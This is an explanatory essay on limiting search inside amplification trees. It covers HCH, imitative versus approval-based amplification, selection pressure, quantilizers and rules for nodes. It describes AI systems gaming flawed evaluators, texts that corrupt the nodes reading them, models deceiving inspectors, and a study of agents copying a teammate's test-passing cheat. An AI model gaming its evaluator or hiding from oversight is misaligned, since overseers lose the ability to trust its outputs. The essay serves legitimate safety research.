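# Limits on search and strong optimization inside amplification trees

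## How amplification trees work and why search inside them is dangerous

An amplification tree is a way of answering a question that is too big for one person or AI model to answer alone. Whoever receives the question breaks it into subquestions and gives each one to a separate helper, who can break it down further. The answers come back up the tree until the person at the top has enough to reply. Each person or model in the tree is called a node. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in the second half of the 2010s as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

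Amplification trees are appealing because each node does a small piece of work that a careful human could do and understand. Problems arise when a node searches for an answer instead of working one out, meaning that it generates many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. The evaluator that scores them may be a person, a model, another subtree or a formal checker, and it will usually have flaws. A candidate can score best because it is good or because it exploits a flaw, and exploitation becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

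### One question in a tree

Ought is a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning among many people. Its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of calculating 351 × 5019 when each person has only 15 minutes. The person at the top might ask two subquestions, 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. A different person handles each one and sees only that subquestion. The person who receives 300 × 5019 can ask another person for 3 × 5019, get back 15,057, and add two zeros. The person at the top then adds the two replies, 1,505,700 and 250,950, to 5,019 and answers 1,761,669. To keep the tree finite, the person at the top starts with a budget of calls. Anyone who asks a subquestion passes on part of their budget and gets back whatever the helper did not use.

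Mistakes travel up the tree along with answers. If the person working on 300 × 5019 leaves off a zero and returns 150,570, the final answer becomes 406,539, unless the person at the top notices that this is far too small.

With no limit on the budget, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer the same person would give if they too had the machine. Because this definition refers to itself, expanding it produces an endless tree of copies of one person, each able to consult more copies. Nobody can build HCH, but it precisely describes what a person would conclude with unlimited help from themselves, so it serves as a target for systems that people can build.

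The recursion ends if the person answers easy questions directly and splits hard ones into easier ones, but if they pass every question on unchanged, it becomes an infinite chain in which nobody does any work. When the questions do not get easier, more than one pattern of answers can satisfy the definition of HCH, some of them strange. One is a "universal answer", a text so compelling that anyone who receives it, in reply to any question, writes it out again as their own reply. Every copy of the person then imitates every other copy perfectly, as HCH requires. This case is exotic, but milder versions of it are a serious worry.

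### From slow trees to fast models

Trees are slow to run, since a tree with ten subquestions per node and ten levels needs more than a billion nodes to produce a single answer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a loop that gets some of the benefit of a huge tree while only ever running a small one.

The loop starts with a human expert, H, and a model, X, whose answers are random. H takes a question, asks a fixed number of subquestions, reads X's answers to them, and writes a final answer. H and several copies of X form a combined system, Amplify^H(X), and training adjusts X to predict that system's answers. In the first rounds the subanswers are noise, so X learns to answer only the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then use X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, X learns to answer these too, and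 the range of questions X can handle keeps growing. Producing the better but slower answers is called amplification, and training the fast model on them is called distillation. A separate model learns to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers, so the human doesn't have to take part in every example.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as quickly as a model that trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program stood in for the human, so the result shows that the loop can be stable, but not whether people can break up questions that matter.

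Engineers now routinely build trees of language models. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents that hand subtasks to new instances of themselves, and the model decides when to delegate, what to ask and how to combine the results. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes a small version of distillation, in which a much smaller model is trained on filtered runs from a large model that calls other language models. Filtering is already a mild form of search, because it selects the runs the small model learns from.

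### Imitation, approval and two kinds of failure

Distillation can have either of two targets. In imitative amplification, training pushes the model towards the answer that the tree would give. In approval-based amplification, the model proposes answers, the tree rates them, and training pushes the model towards whatever the tree would rate highest. Suppose the question is 351 × 5019 and the tree's own answer is 1,761,669. An imitative model learns to give that answer. An approval-based model learns the same answer if the tree works out the whole product when rating. But if the tree checks only that the number is close to 350 × 5000 and ends in a 9, the wrong answer 1,760,009 also gets the top rating.

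Imitation and approval-seeking also have different limits. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that perfect imitation, with unlimited data, model size and training time, converges on HCH. HCH consists entirely of humans whom the designers choose and instruct, so Hubinger hopes that all the optimization in it will come from people who mean well. Perfect approval-seeking converges on a tree in which people alternate with models that search for the answer those people will rate highest. If a text can game human approval, as many existing texts do, such a tree contains an incentive to game people at every other level.

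Approval still has advantages. Training on ratings can help where the tree's own answers are poor or hard to reproduce, and it can teach a model to break up problems better than the original humans did. Imitation can also involve search. William_S (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that the two methods can lead to the same result, because the human whom the model imitates may do anything, including search over all possible outputs for the one that scores best. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected in the comments that such a scheme no longer resembles imitation learning. They have a point about the label, but the practical worry remains, because a model that imitates people who search will reproduce what their searches find.

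How much this matters depends on whether the failure is benign or malign. A benign failure is an honest mistake or an inability to answer, like the missing zero above. Benign failures can do great harm when the stakes are high, and outsiders can exploit them, but they do not systematically work against the user. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues the wrong goal, so its output is in effect optimized against the user's interests.

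Search can turn a benign failure into a malign one. Suppose a system makes an innocent error and slightly misunderstands what someone wants, then examines every available plan and picks the one that best fits its understanding. That plan may rank first because it exploits the error. The same error would have done little harm if the system had simply proposed a sensible plan.

### Where search can occur

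Search can occur inside one node, across many nodes together, in the training that distils the tree, or inside the trained model.

Search inside a node is the easiest kind to see, and William_S writes it out as a short procedure. The node starts with an ordinary answer. It then draws another candidate from the set of possible answers, uses an amplified model to evaluate it, keeps it if it is better than the current best, and repeats. Anyone who can read the node's instructions can spot this loop and count how many times it runs.

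A group can also search when no single member does. Christiano's *universality and security amplification* describes two ways this happens. In the first, a node might ask one helper "What does the user want?", receive a description of the user's values, and ask another helper what behaviour is best according to those values. Each question looks harmless, but together they make up the search over plans from the mistaken-picture example. In the second, nodes pass on arguments, phrasings and habits that they find convincing, so the most convincing ones become more common, whether or not they are true. Hubinger is referring to the same process when he hopes that the optimization in HCH will not come from "memetic selection".

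In training, search takes the form of many small adjustments. A standard method called REINFORCE draws an answer x from the model, obtains the evaluator's score for it, and changes the model's parameters in the direction

score(x) × ∇ log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to x, and ∇ log p(x) is the direction of change that would raise that probability fastest. Over many draws, high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Wei Dai, commenting on William_S's post, spelled out the consequence. If the evaluator has any exploitable flaw and training goes on long enough, the model will sooner or later produce an answer that exploits it. The update then makes that answer more likely, so it turns up again and receives another push, until the model gives it with high probability. William_S agreed, and thought that imitation of people who search has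 the same problem.

Developers of recursive agents now design around a similar problem. When a model invents its own subtask, no answer key exists, so in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) the model also writes the rubric for judging whether it succeeded. Because the same parameters produce the solution and the rubric, the developers avoided training the rubric on the task reward. Otherwise, the two could adapt to each other and raise scores without improving the work.

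The tree only generates training data, and Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve problems in a completely different way from the humans who split them up. For instance, it could have learned to weigh many possible outputs internally and choose among them. For Hubinger, the important distinction is between a model that chooses outputs by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and one that chooses them for their consequences. The two can behave alike for a long time. Even if every person in the tree follows a rule, that does not by itself determine which kind of model training produces, and finding out requires some way of inspecting the model.

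### The one-in-a-million answer

These cases can be compared by how hard each process selects. The base distribution gives the probability of each answer that a trusted source, such as a careful human, would ordinarily give. Selection pressure is the number of answers one would have to draw from this distribution to match what the process produces, or the logarithm of that number in bits. Christiano gives a precise version in *universality and security amplification*. If μ(x) is the ordinary probability of x and η(x) is its probability under the process, the selection pressure is the largest value of log(η(x)/μ(x)) over all x. He wrote this for the questions that reach a node and expected someone to find a better definition, but it also works for answers. Taking the best of n candidates can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because an answer can win only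 if it is among the n draws. Best-of-n search therefore exerts at most log₂ n bits of pressure.

Now suppose that one ordinary answer in a million fools the evaluator into giving it the top score. Call this probability p. A single draw avoids such an answer with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fooling answer is in the pool, and so wins, is

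1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For small n this is close to n × p. For a million draws it is close to 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718.

| Candidates | Selection pressure (bits) | Chance that the winner fools the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 3.3 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | about 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 23.3 | about 99.995% |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. Only one in a million ordinary answers fools it, which would be an excellent record for a human reviewer, but a search through ten million candidates still returns an answer that fools it almost every time.

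The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. If a model produces a million near-copies of the same few answers, the pool contains far fewer real chances to hit the flaw. If the generator uses the scores to steer towards better-scoring candidates, it can reach a fooling answer in many fewer draws. This is why the measure counts the ordinary samples needed to match a process rather than the candidates the process generates.

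The calculation also assumes that the fooling answer outscores every honest one. Suppose instead that one honest answer in a thousand earns the same top score, and that the node picks at random among ties. Honest top scorers then outnumber fooling ones a thousand to one, so a fooling answer wins only about once in a thousand searches, however large the pool grows. The danger is therefore worst on questions where honest answers rarely earn the top score, which tend to be the hard questions that make people want a search.

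The final assumption is that p stays fixed. An evaluator could lower p by examining each candidate more carefully as the pool size n grows. Training can raise p when an update makes a fooling answer more likely on the next draw.

People who disagree about how much search to allow do not dispute this mechanism. They disagree about how rare fooling answers are, whether anyone can make them rarer as fast as search finds them, and how much useful work would be lost by searching less.

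### Answers that corrupt their readers

Search can return a wrong answer with a high score, but it can also return an adversarial output that changes the behaviour of the node that reads it. Christiano's *universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, for instance a clever argument that persuades one member of the tree to sabotage the rest. Extra copies of the node don't prevent this, because ten copies of one person who read the same argument will all fall for it. They do help against random lapses, since a large group will rarely have two members lapse at the same moment. The node above then reads the corrupted node's answer, so the attack can spread up the tree.

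Search makes this worse in a way not shown in the table. To score a million candidates, the evaluator has to read all of them, including the ones it rejects, so a text can corrupt the evaluator without being selected.

The best current evidence on how behaviour spreads between AI agents comes from a setting that only partly resembles a tree. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44%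 of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were colleagues looking at one another's code, with no parent node above them. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that correct code could not pass, so they could copy it without being corrupted in any deeper sense. Models also differed sharply, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Another of Vaid's results is mildly encouraging for trees. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents without that history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure fell to 39%. Nodes in an amplification tree are fresh in this sense, since they receive a short text and none of the history behind it. A short text can still carry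 an attack, but it carries less than a whole conversation.

Researchers have proposed three responses to these dangers. The strictest forbids search, so that every node reasons as a careful person would and never picks the best of a large pool of candidates. A more permissive response limits search, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary answers instead of the single best one. The most ambitious allows strong search and makes the evaluator robust enough to withstand it, partly through security amplification, which tries to combine many nodes into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

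## Forbidding search: nodes that only reason as careful people would

The strictest response is to keep search out of the tree altogether. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for building trees this way and training models to imitate them. William Saunders, who posts as William_S, replied that imitation doesn't rule anything out unless someone also sets rules for what the imitated people may do. Writing those rules is most of the difficulty.

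### Hubinger's argument from the optimum

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs fall short of what the designers asked for. Hubinger wanted to judge whether a loss function is safe without knowing which architecture or training method will be used with it, so he looked at the models that reach the lowest possible loss. A loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if every such model is at least trying to do what we want.

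One commenter asked why the definition includes the word "trying", since an optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger answered that the optimum he has in mind, HCH, still makes honest mistakes, and he wants to count it as aligned. A model can therefore meet his definition if its failures are benign, but not if they are malign.

Hubinger thinks the lowest possible loss matters, even though no real training run reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal when it is optimized hard. A loss that produces well-behaved models today could produce bad ones when stronger training pushes it lower. If designers know that the lowest point is safe, they at least know that low loss still goes with good behaviour at the extreme. Hubinger doesn't call this a guarantee. Short of the optimum, a model can still learn some other goal that happens to go along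 with low loss, or behave well only to get through training.

For imitative amplification, designers can work out the optimum. The loss measures the difference between the answer the model, M, gives and the answer a human, H, gives while consulting M. It reaches zero when M answers every question as H would with M's help. M then behaves like H consulting M, and repeatedly replacing M with this description leaves a tree that contains only humans.

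Unrolling approval-based amplification in the same way gives a tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval. Predicting what this tree does would require knowing which of all possible texts a person would approve of most at each step, and nobody knows that. Hubinger raises the same objection to debate, a training method in which two models argue in front of a human judge. People can reason about how a group of humans will behave, but it is very hard to be confident about how superhuman models will play a game of persuading humans, especially since false claims may sometimes be easier to defend than true ones.

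Hubinger mentions a way to turn approval back into imitation. H could write an answer first, then look at M's answer and rate how close the two are. The highest-rated answer is then the one H would have given, and the optimum is HCH again. He doubts this would work with real people, because H still has to read M's answer, and reading it could change how H thinks about the comparison. An automatic measure of distance would avoid this problem.

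Another commenter objected that no loss could ever pass Hubinger's test. If any optimal model were changed to hack the operating system before giving its usual answer, its answers and therefore its loss would stay the same, but nobody would call it aligned. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output, so the hacking model's output would differ. This answers the objection, but a loss that only compares texts doesn't cover those other channels.

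Paul Christiano had a more practical worry, according to a commenter who had discussed it with him by email. At some point the tree becomes more capable than the model learning from it, so the model cannot match it. Training then picks whichever imperfect copy counts as "closest", and that copy may be no good unless the measure of closeness is rather sophisticated. The commenter suggested that the tree could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Hubinger's argument doesn't settle Christiano's worry, because it concerns only the perfect copy.

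The argument also depends on the people in HCH doing their own thinking. Hubinger's condition is that designers can instruct them not to do things like "instantiate arbitrary Turing machines". A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and a tree of people can act as one. Suppose a node wants to know the state of some program after a thousand steps. It asks a helper for the state after 999 steps and applies one trivial instruction to the reply. The helper does the same with 998, and so on. Everyone in the chain is honest and careful, but the program determines the answer. If the program searches for the text that most impresses its reader, the tree will return that text regardless of the good intentions of the people running it.

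Hubinger is optimistic that such instructions would be enough, since HCH is "just a bunch of humans". A commenter pointed out that human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. The objection is fair, because knowing what a tree consists of makes it easier to analyse but doesn't replace the analysis.

### Two routes to the highest-rated answer

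Saunders objected that imitation and approval-seeking can lead to the same result. In his set-up, M1 is the current model and M2 is an amplified version of it, made by running many copies of M1 together. Y is a question and D is the set of possible answers. D has a handful of members if the answer is a move in a video game, but is finite and enormous if the answer is up to 100 characters long.

His update for imitation learning has these steps:

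1. Ask M1 for an answer to Y and call it X*, the best so far.
2. Draw another answer, X, from D.
3. Ask M2 how good X is as an answer to Y, and ask the same about X*.
4. If X gets the higher rating, it becomes the new X*.
5. After a set number of draws, adjust M1 so that it gives X* with higher probability.

The alternative is REINFORCE, the training method from the previous section. It samples X from M1's distribution, rates it with M2, and adjusts M1 in the direction rating(X) × ∇ log p(X), where p(X) is M1's probability of giving X.

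To see how the two proceed, suppose that Y has only three possible answers: a vague one, a good one, and a wrong one that M2 rates highest because it flatters the reader. Most models keep an internal score for each answer and convert these scores into probabilities with a standard formula, the softmax. For such a model, the average REINFORCE push on the score of X is p(X) × (rating(X) − average rating).

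| Answer | M2's rating | M1's starting probability | Average REINFORCE push at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.2 | 70% | −0.086 |
| Good | 0.6 | 29% | +0.080 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 1% | +0.006 |

The imitation update selects the flattering answer almost at once. If each draw from D is equally likely to be any of the three answers, ten draws include the flattering one more than 98% of the time. It then becomes X*, and M1 learns to give it. This happens even though M1 hardly ever gave this answer before, because the draws come from D, not M1.

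REINFORCE reaches the same result more slowly. At the start the average rating is 0.323, and nearly all of the increase in probability goes to the good answer, so for a while training seems to be working. But as the vague answer disappears, the average rises towards 0.6 and the good answer loses its advantage. The flattering answer is still rated 0.3 above the average, so its probability keeps growing until it displaces the good answer. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both methods converge on the answer in D that M2 rates highest.

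Conversely, reinforcement learning behaves like imitation if the reward is 1 for whatever M2 did and 0 for everything else.

Away from this limit, the two methods differ a lot. There are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so random draws from D would almost never produce a sensible sentence. Saunders expects imitation to learn faster when human examples give the model a good start. Saunders also expects it to produce fewer surprises, because it uses only processes that humans have demonstrated. REINFORCE could do better when the human examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

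Wei Dai did not see why an imitator would look for X*. If M2 does only a limited search because its designers worry about safety, he argued, a model that imitates M2 should learn only the result of that limited search. Rohin Shah went further and said that both of Saunders's updates were reinforcement learning. If an ordinary reward replaces M2's rating, the "imitation" update becomes a familiar mixture of random search and gradient steps. Shah's own version of imitation is much simpler. It involves asking M2 many questions, recording its answers, and training M1 on those pairs. Hubinger agreed and classed both of Saunders's schemes as approval-based.

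Saunders replied that an unlimited search by the imitated human is "available in imitation by default". Shah's version doesn't remove the problem, because training M1 on M2's recorded answers copies whatever process produced them. A conscientious person with a hard question and thousands of helpers might well decide to try many answers and keep the best one, so the person has to be instructed not to.

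The choice of training method doesn't guarantee that nodes will reason only as careful people would, either. Christiano commented that by "imitation learning" he normally means methods such as inferring a reward from human behaviour and then training a model to maximize it. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* says its author has become less convinced that trustworthy imitation of human behaviour would avert many disasters, because the line between imitation and reinforcement learning turned out to be blurry.

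A single tree can also mix nodes that search with nodes that imitate careful reasoning. In one of Saunders's examples, a model learns to choose moves in a video game by maximizing the answer to "How good is it to take this action?" A second model answers that question by imitating a careful reasoner, who asks what information about the action's consequences would be most useful. A third model answers this by maximizing how useful its reply seems. The second model does no searching, but it bases its judgement on text that search has selected.

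### What the rules could say

Saunders thinks imitation is probably safer when a problem can be broken up without search, and he would use it as much as possible. But the instructions would need to be specific, and he and others have proposed several such instructions.

The simplest rule forbids nodes from searching over strings of text for the one that gets the most approval. It needs to be paired with Hubinger's ban on running arbitrary programs, since otherwise a node could have a program do the search. Together, these rules block searches so large that a one-in-a-million flaw becomes a likely result. Supervisors could check compliance by reading what nodes send to one another, because a node that compares thousands of candidates has to ask the same rating question thousands of times.

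Reading the messages would not catch a search that nobody writes out, such as one a helper might do when a node asks what the world's best engineer would do. Hubinger discusses this difficulty for a different proposal, in which a model only makes predictions and never acts. A model that can say which action is best for someone in a given situation probably has to do some optimization, and he considers it an open question whether anyone can separate optimization from mere modelling. A person who thinks of three ways to phrase a sentence and writes down the best one has also done a small search, and a rule against this would forbid most thinking.

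The obvious compromise is to limit search instead of forbidding it. In an exchange about whether trees could match human creativity, one participant described creative insight as a search with two safeguards: people's habits of thought steer them towards sensible ideas, and they can only consider so many, so they usually find something decent or give up. A tree could copy this by using whatever search habits people can put into words and capping the number of candidates. If one ordinary answer in a million fools the evaluator, a node that looks at 20 candidates will pick a fooling answer at most about once in 50,000 searches.

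Supervisors can easily enforce a limit like this when each candidate is a separate message they can count, but it is much harder when a single helper privately considers a thousand possibilities and reports its favourite. Nobody knows the true rate of fooling answers, and Saunders accepted that researchers still "need to figure out what 'safe limited search' actually looks like". Dai suggested replacing maximization with quantilization, which would limit how strongly a node selects.

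Repeated training could also weaken a limit on search. Saunders once outlined how a tree might carry out an exponentially large search with a reasonable amount of computation. The tree solves small versions of a problem, a model learns from these which branches are not worth exploring, and the next round uses that model to tackle larger versions. Each round takes little computation, but the final model finds answers that would have required a vast search at the beginning. Saunders described this as a way to make trees more capable. It also means that counting the candidates in the current round isn't enough to enforce a limit on search.

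A third rule restricts the answers themselves. Designers define a safe class in advance, and an automatic check discards any answer outside it. In Saunders's example, each move in a debate must be either a sentence from a fixed, human-written library or a single direct quotation from a human text. The rule blocks strings that no person would write, and it is the easiest rule to check because a computer can look up whether a sentence is in the library.

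But safe sentences can combine into an unsafe message. A library of 1,000 sentences allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten, far more than anyone could review. Quotations have a similar weakness, since a text of 100,000 words contains about five billion unbroken passages, and some of them will be misleading out of context. Choosing among approved sentences or passages is therefore still a form of search. The rule also makes it impossible to say anything new, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to solve new problems.

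Saunders's last suggestion is to put a sceptical human judge in front of the evaluator, with orders to discard quickly anything they don't understand. A model that imitates the judge would also discard anything unlike its training data. He offered this tentatively and said it might fail in some obvious way. The judge can reject too much, because throwing away good answers does little harm when there are plenty of them. Suppose the judge rejects half of all honest answers and 99% of the fooling ones. If a search covers a million candidates, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the evaluator, the judge lowers the chance that a fooling answer reaches the evaluator from about 63% to about 1%.

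That argument depends mostly on the 99% figure, which might hold for candidates from an ordinary source. But if training rewards answers for getting past the judge, the model will learn to produce clear, familiar-sounding text, and this judge would let through falsehoods written that way. The judge also has to read at least part of a text before rejecting it. Designers could test the arrangement by planting answers they know to be bad and counting how many get through, although this measures only the kinds of bad answer they thought of.

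All of these checks apply to the tree, not to the model that learns from it. *Confucianism in AI Alignment* argues that optimization is an internal property that cannot be inferred from behaviour. It also argues that a model that does no searching can still exploit a flaw in its training signal by accident, and that training will reward it just as much as if it had done so on purpose. Forbidding search makes such accidents rarer but does not fix the flaw.

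Hubinger proposes that a person inspect the trained model each time the imitation target changes, with help from the previous version of the model and from transparency tools, which try to show what a model is computing internally. The timing matters because a model that has already learned to deceive may hide what it is doing. He also considers training the model directly to pass the inspection. This could keep deception from developing, but it could also teach the model to look harmless to the inspector. He thinks this training could work worse with approval-based amplification, because the model has a direct incentive to fool the inspector, or it could work better, because the model has learned to give the inspector more helpful information.

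### Who would write the rules

Discussions of HCH often don't specify who the humans are or what they know. Saunders described three pictures of HCH, each giving a different reason to expect the tree to be safe.

In the picture called Mechanical Turk, after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a worker named Bob receives a question in ordinary language. Bob thinks briefly, sends subquestions to other workers, and combines their replies. The case for safety is that Bob means well and thinks like a human, and that the messages are in plain language, so supervisors can read them. There is no rulebook, so any limit on search depends on Bob's good sense.

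The Lookup Table removes Bob. An AI safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million queries that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each query, the team writes the subquestions to ask and simple code for combining the answers. A node looks up its query and follows that entry. If no entry contains a search, no node searches, and an inspector could in principle confirm this by reading the whole table. Writing the table would take about 8,300 person-years at ten minutes per entry.

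The Overseer's Manual falls in between. Alice's team writes a manual on how to break up questions safely, and Bob studies and applies it while the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it has a good idea of what they will do. Saunders compares this to translation. People can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, even though nobody could list every such sentence with its translation. Similarly, Bob is in effect a compressed version of a table too large to write down.

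In some designs, a lookup table could replace the human at each node. These designs protect nodes from adversarial text by letting each one see only a very short message, an arrangement called low-bandwidth oversight. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) calculates that between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs correspond to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or to arbitrary phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Because the set of inputs is finite, designers could record what the human does with each one and use the record in place of the human. The lower end, 10⁸, is the size of Alice's table. So anyone who doubts that a table could do some task should also doubt that a tree of people with such short messages could do it.

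Saunders thinks the Mechanical Turk picture leaves out the most important part of the case for safety. He would find it hard to trust such a tree to keep growing without at some point handing control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe computation. In the other two pictures, Alice's team has thought about this risk beforehand. In Saunders's view, the people in the tree only need to refrain from sabotage, because safety comes from the design of their instructions.

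Wei Dai replied that this gives up part of the appeal of amplification, which was that a system that learns to reason in ways people endorse might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob is only decompressing a table, the researchers again have to notice and solve every important problem before they build anything. Saunders partly agreed. He noted that a person with a manual can still notice a typo in a question and answer it correctly, and that people writing a table could add misspelled versions of every question and a thousand sanity checks. He has also pointed out that instructions in ordinary language are much easier to write than a formal algorithm, but harder to verify.

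This trade-off affects every rule about search. "Don't look for the answer that will get the most approval" takes one line in a manual, and Bob will understand its intent, but nobody can prove that he will apply it correctly in every case. Anyone can verify the rule in the table, but only because the table already specifies what to do with every question. Another commenter worried that people would understand the same words slightly differently, so meanings would drift as questions pass down the tree. A manual can reduce this drift with definitions and examples, but it would have to define "search" with particular care.

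### Whether a restricted tree is safe only because it does little

Strict rules may make the tree safe only by stopping it from doing anything useful. In the discussion of Hubinger's argument, a commenter doubted that a tree with low-bandwidth oversight could do complex tasks at all without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger was also sceptical of low-bandwidth oversight, but said that this was an objection to the tree's competitiveness, meaning whether it can do what people want advanced AI to do without using too many resources. He had claimed only that the tree would be aligned.

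The commenter then pointed out that if competitiveness doesn't count, alignment is trivial. Designers could instruct everyone in HCH to answer only simple arithmetic questions. That tree would never deceive anyone, but it would be useless for anything that matters. So the claim that HCH is aligned seems to mean little unless it also specifies some level of ability.

Hubinger conceded the point and restated his view. He thought an HCH built from actual humans with careful instructions was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a particular group of humans with particular instructions, because nobody knows what strange measures might be needed to reach a given level of ability.

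The restated view is more modest and more useful, but it is a judgement about which failure is more likely, and nobody has built a tree that could test it. Saunders had described the same trade-off. Nodes that receive plenty of information could be competent but might end up working against the user, while nodes that can handle only a narrow set of queries could be safe but not competent. He was unsure whether any point in between is both safe and competent enough.

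An uncompetitive tree does no harm by itself, but it can lead to the other kind of failure, because people who need answers it cannot give will be tempted to relax its rules or use something else. Hubinger says that developers should not build an unsafe system just because the safe one is weaker, and should race a more reckless rival only as a last resort. Saunders worried that imitation might be unable to solve many problems without a search for approval, and he was not sure how it could find better ways to break up questions than humans already use. Where imitation fell short, he would use approval-based training instead, which would bring back the dangers of searching for approval.

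## Bounding search: nodes that quantilize

In the comments on William_S's post, Wei Dai suggested quantilizing instead of maximizing, which is a middle course between forbidding search and allowing it freely. Saunders's reply was about making the evaluator more robust and didn't take up the suggestion. But his post had already said that people might want to limit how far a trained model can drift from the human demonstrations, and a quantilizer sets such a limit. It favours high-scoring answers, but never makes any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour.

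### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, where D(a) is the probability that a trusted source would give answer a. It also needs a score U(a) for each answer and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the answers by score, goes down the list until the base probabilities add up to q, and picks at random from that top group, keeping the proportions of the base distribution. Its probability Q(a) of returning answer a is therefore

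- D(a)/q, if a lies wholly inside the top fraction q;
- whatever probability is left over, if a lies on the boundary;
- 0, if a lies below it.

Here is a 0.1-quantilizer choosing among four answers:

| Answer | Score | Base probability | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.9 | 2% | 20% |
| Good | 0.8 | 5% | 50% |
| Fair | 0.6 | 13% | 30% |
| Vague | 0.3 | 80% | 0% |

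The excellent and good answers use up 7 of the 10 percentage points, and the fair answer fills the other 3. A maximizer would return the excellent answer every time. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the trusted source, and as q shrinks towards 0 it turns into a maximizer over the answers the source might give.

An approximate quantilizer is easy to build with a language model. A model that imitates careful people writes some candidates, an evaluator scores them, and the scores give a rough threshold for the top 1% (q = 0.01). The node then samples more candidates until one scores above the threshold, which takes about 100 samples on average.

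### The bound and what makes it optimal

The case for quantilizing concerns harms that the score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of answer a, which can be zero or positive and which nobody needs to know. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the expected cost of the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the trusted source. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The bound holds for every cost function, even one an adversary designs after studying the quantilizer.

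Taylor also proved that no other procedure with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. A procedure with the guarantee must keep within the bound for every cost function, including one that is zero everywhere except at a single answer a. For that function, the bound limits the probability of returning a to at most D(a)/q. The same is true of every answer, so each has its own cap. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under these caps because it gives the best answer as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

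This kind of optimality is narrow because it concerns the evaluator's score, which may not track real quality, and assumes no knowledge of where the hidden costs lie.

For a node in an amplification tree, the cost can be 1 for any answer that fools the evaluator and 0 for the rest. If one in a million ordinary answers would fool the evaluator, a node with q = 0.01 returns such an answer at most once in 10,000 times. When fooling answers get the top score, they all land in the top 1%, so the rate is exactly one in 10,000. The earlier search through a million candidates would return one about 63% of the time.

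A larger pool does not raise this rate. If the node draws 10,000 candidates and picks one of the best 100, the pool has about a 1% chance of containing a fooling answer, and the node then has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. But quantilizing does not protect the evaluator from candidates that corrupt their reader, so a small pool is safer.

If the worst answers are concentrated at the very top of the ranking, a node could also skip the top, for instance by picking between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles. In the discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, one commenter accepts this for tasks like stacking blocks, where a 99th-percentile action is good enough and most of the danger comes from edge cases at the 99.99th. Someone who knew exactly how the evaluator's errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always choose the answer there. But small mistakes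 about that distribution can change the result a lot, and people seldom know much about the errors of an evaluator they are worried about.

### Best-of-n and limits on the average

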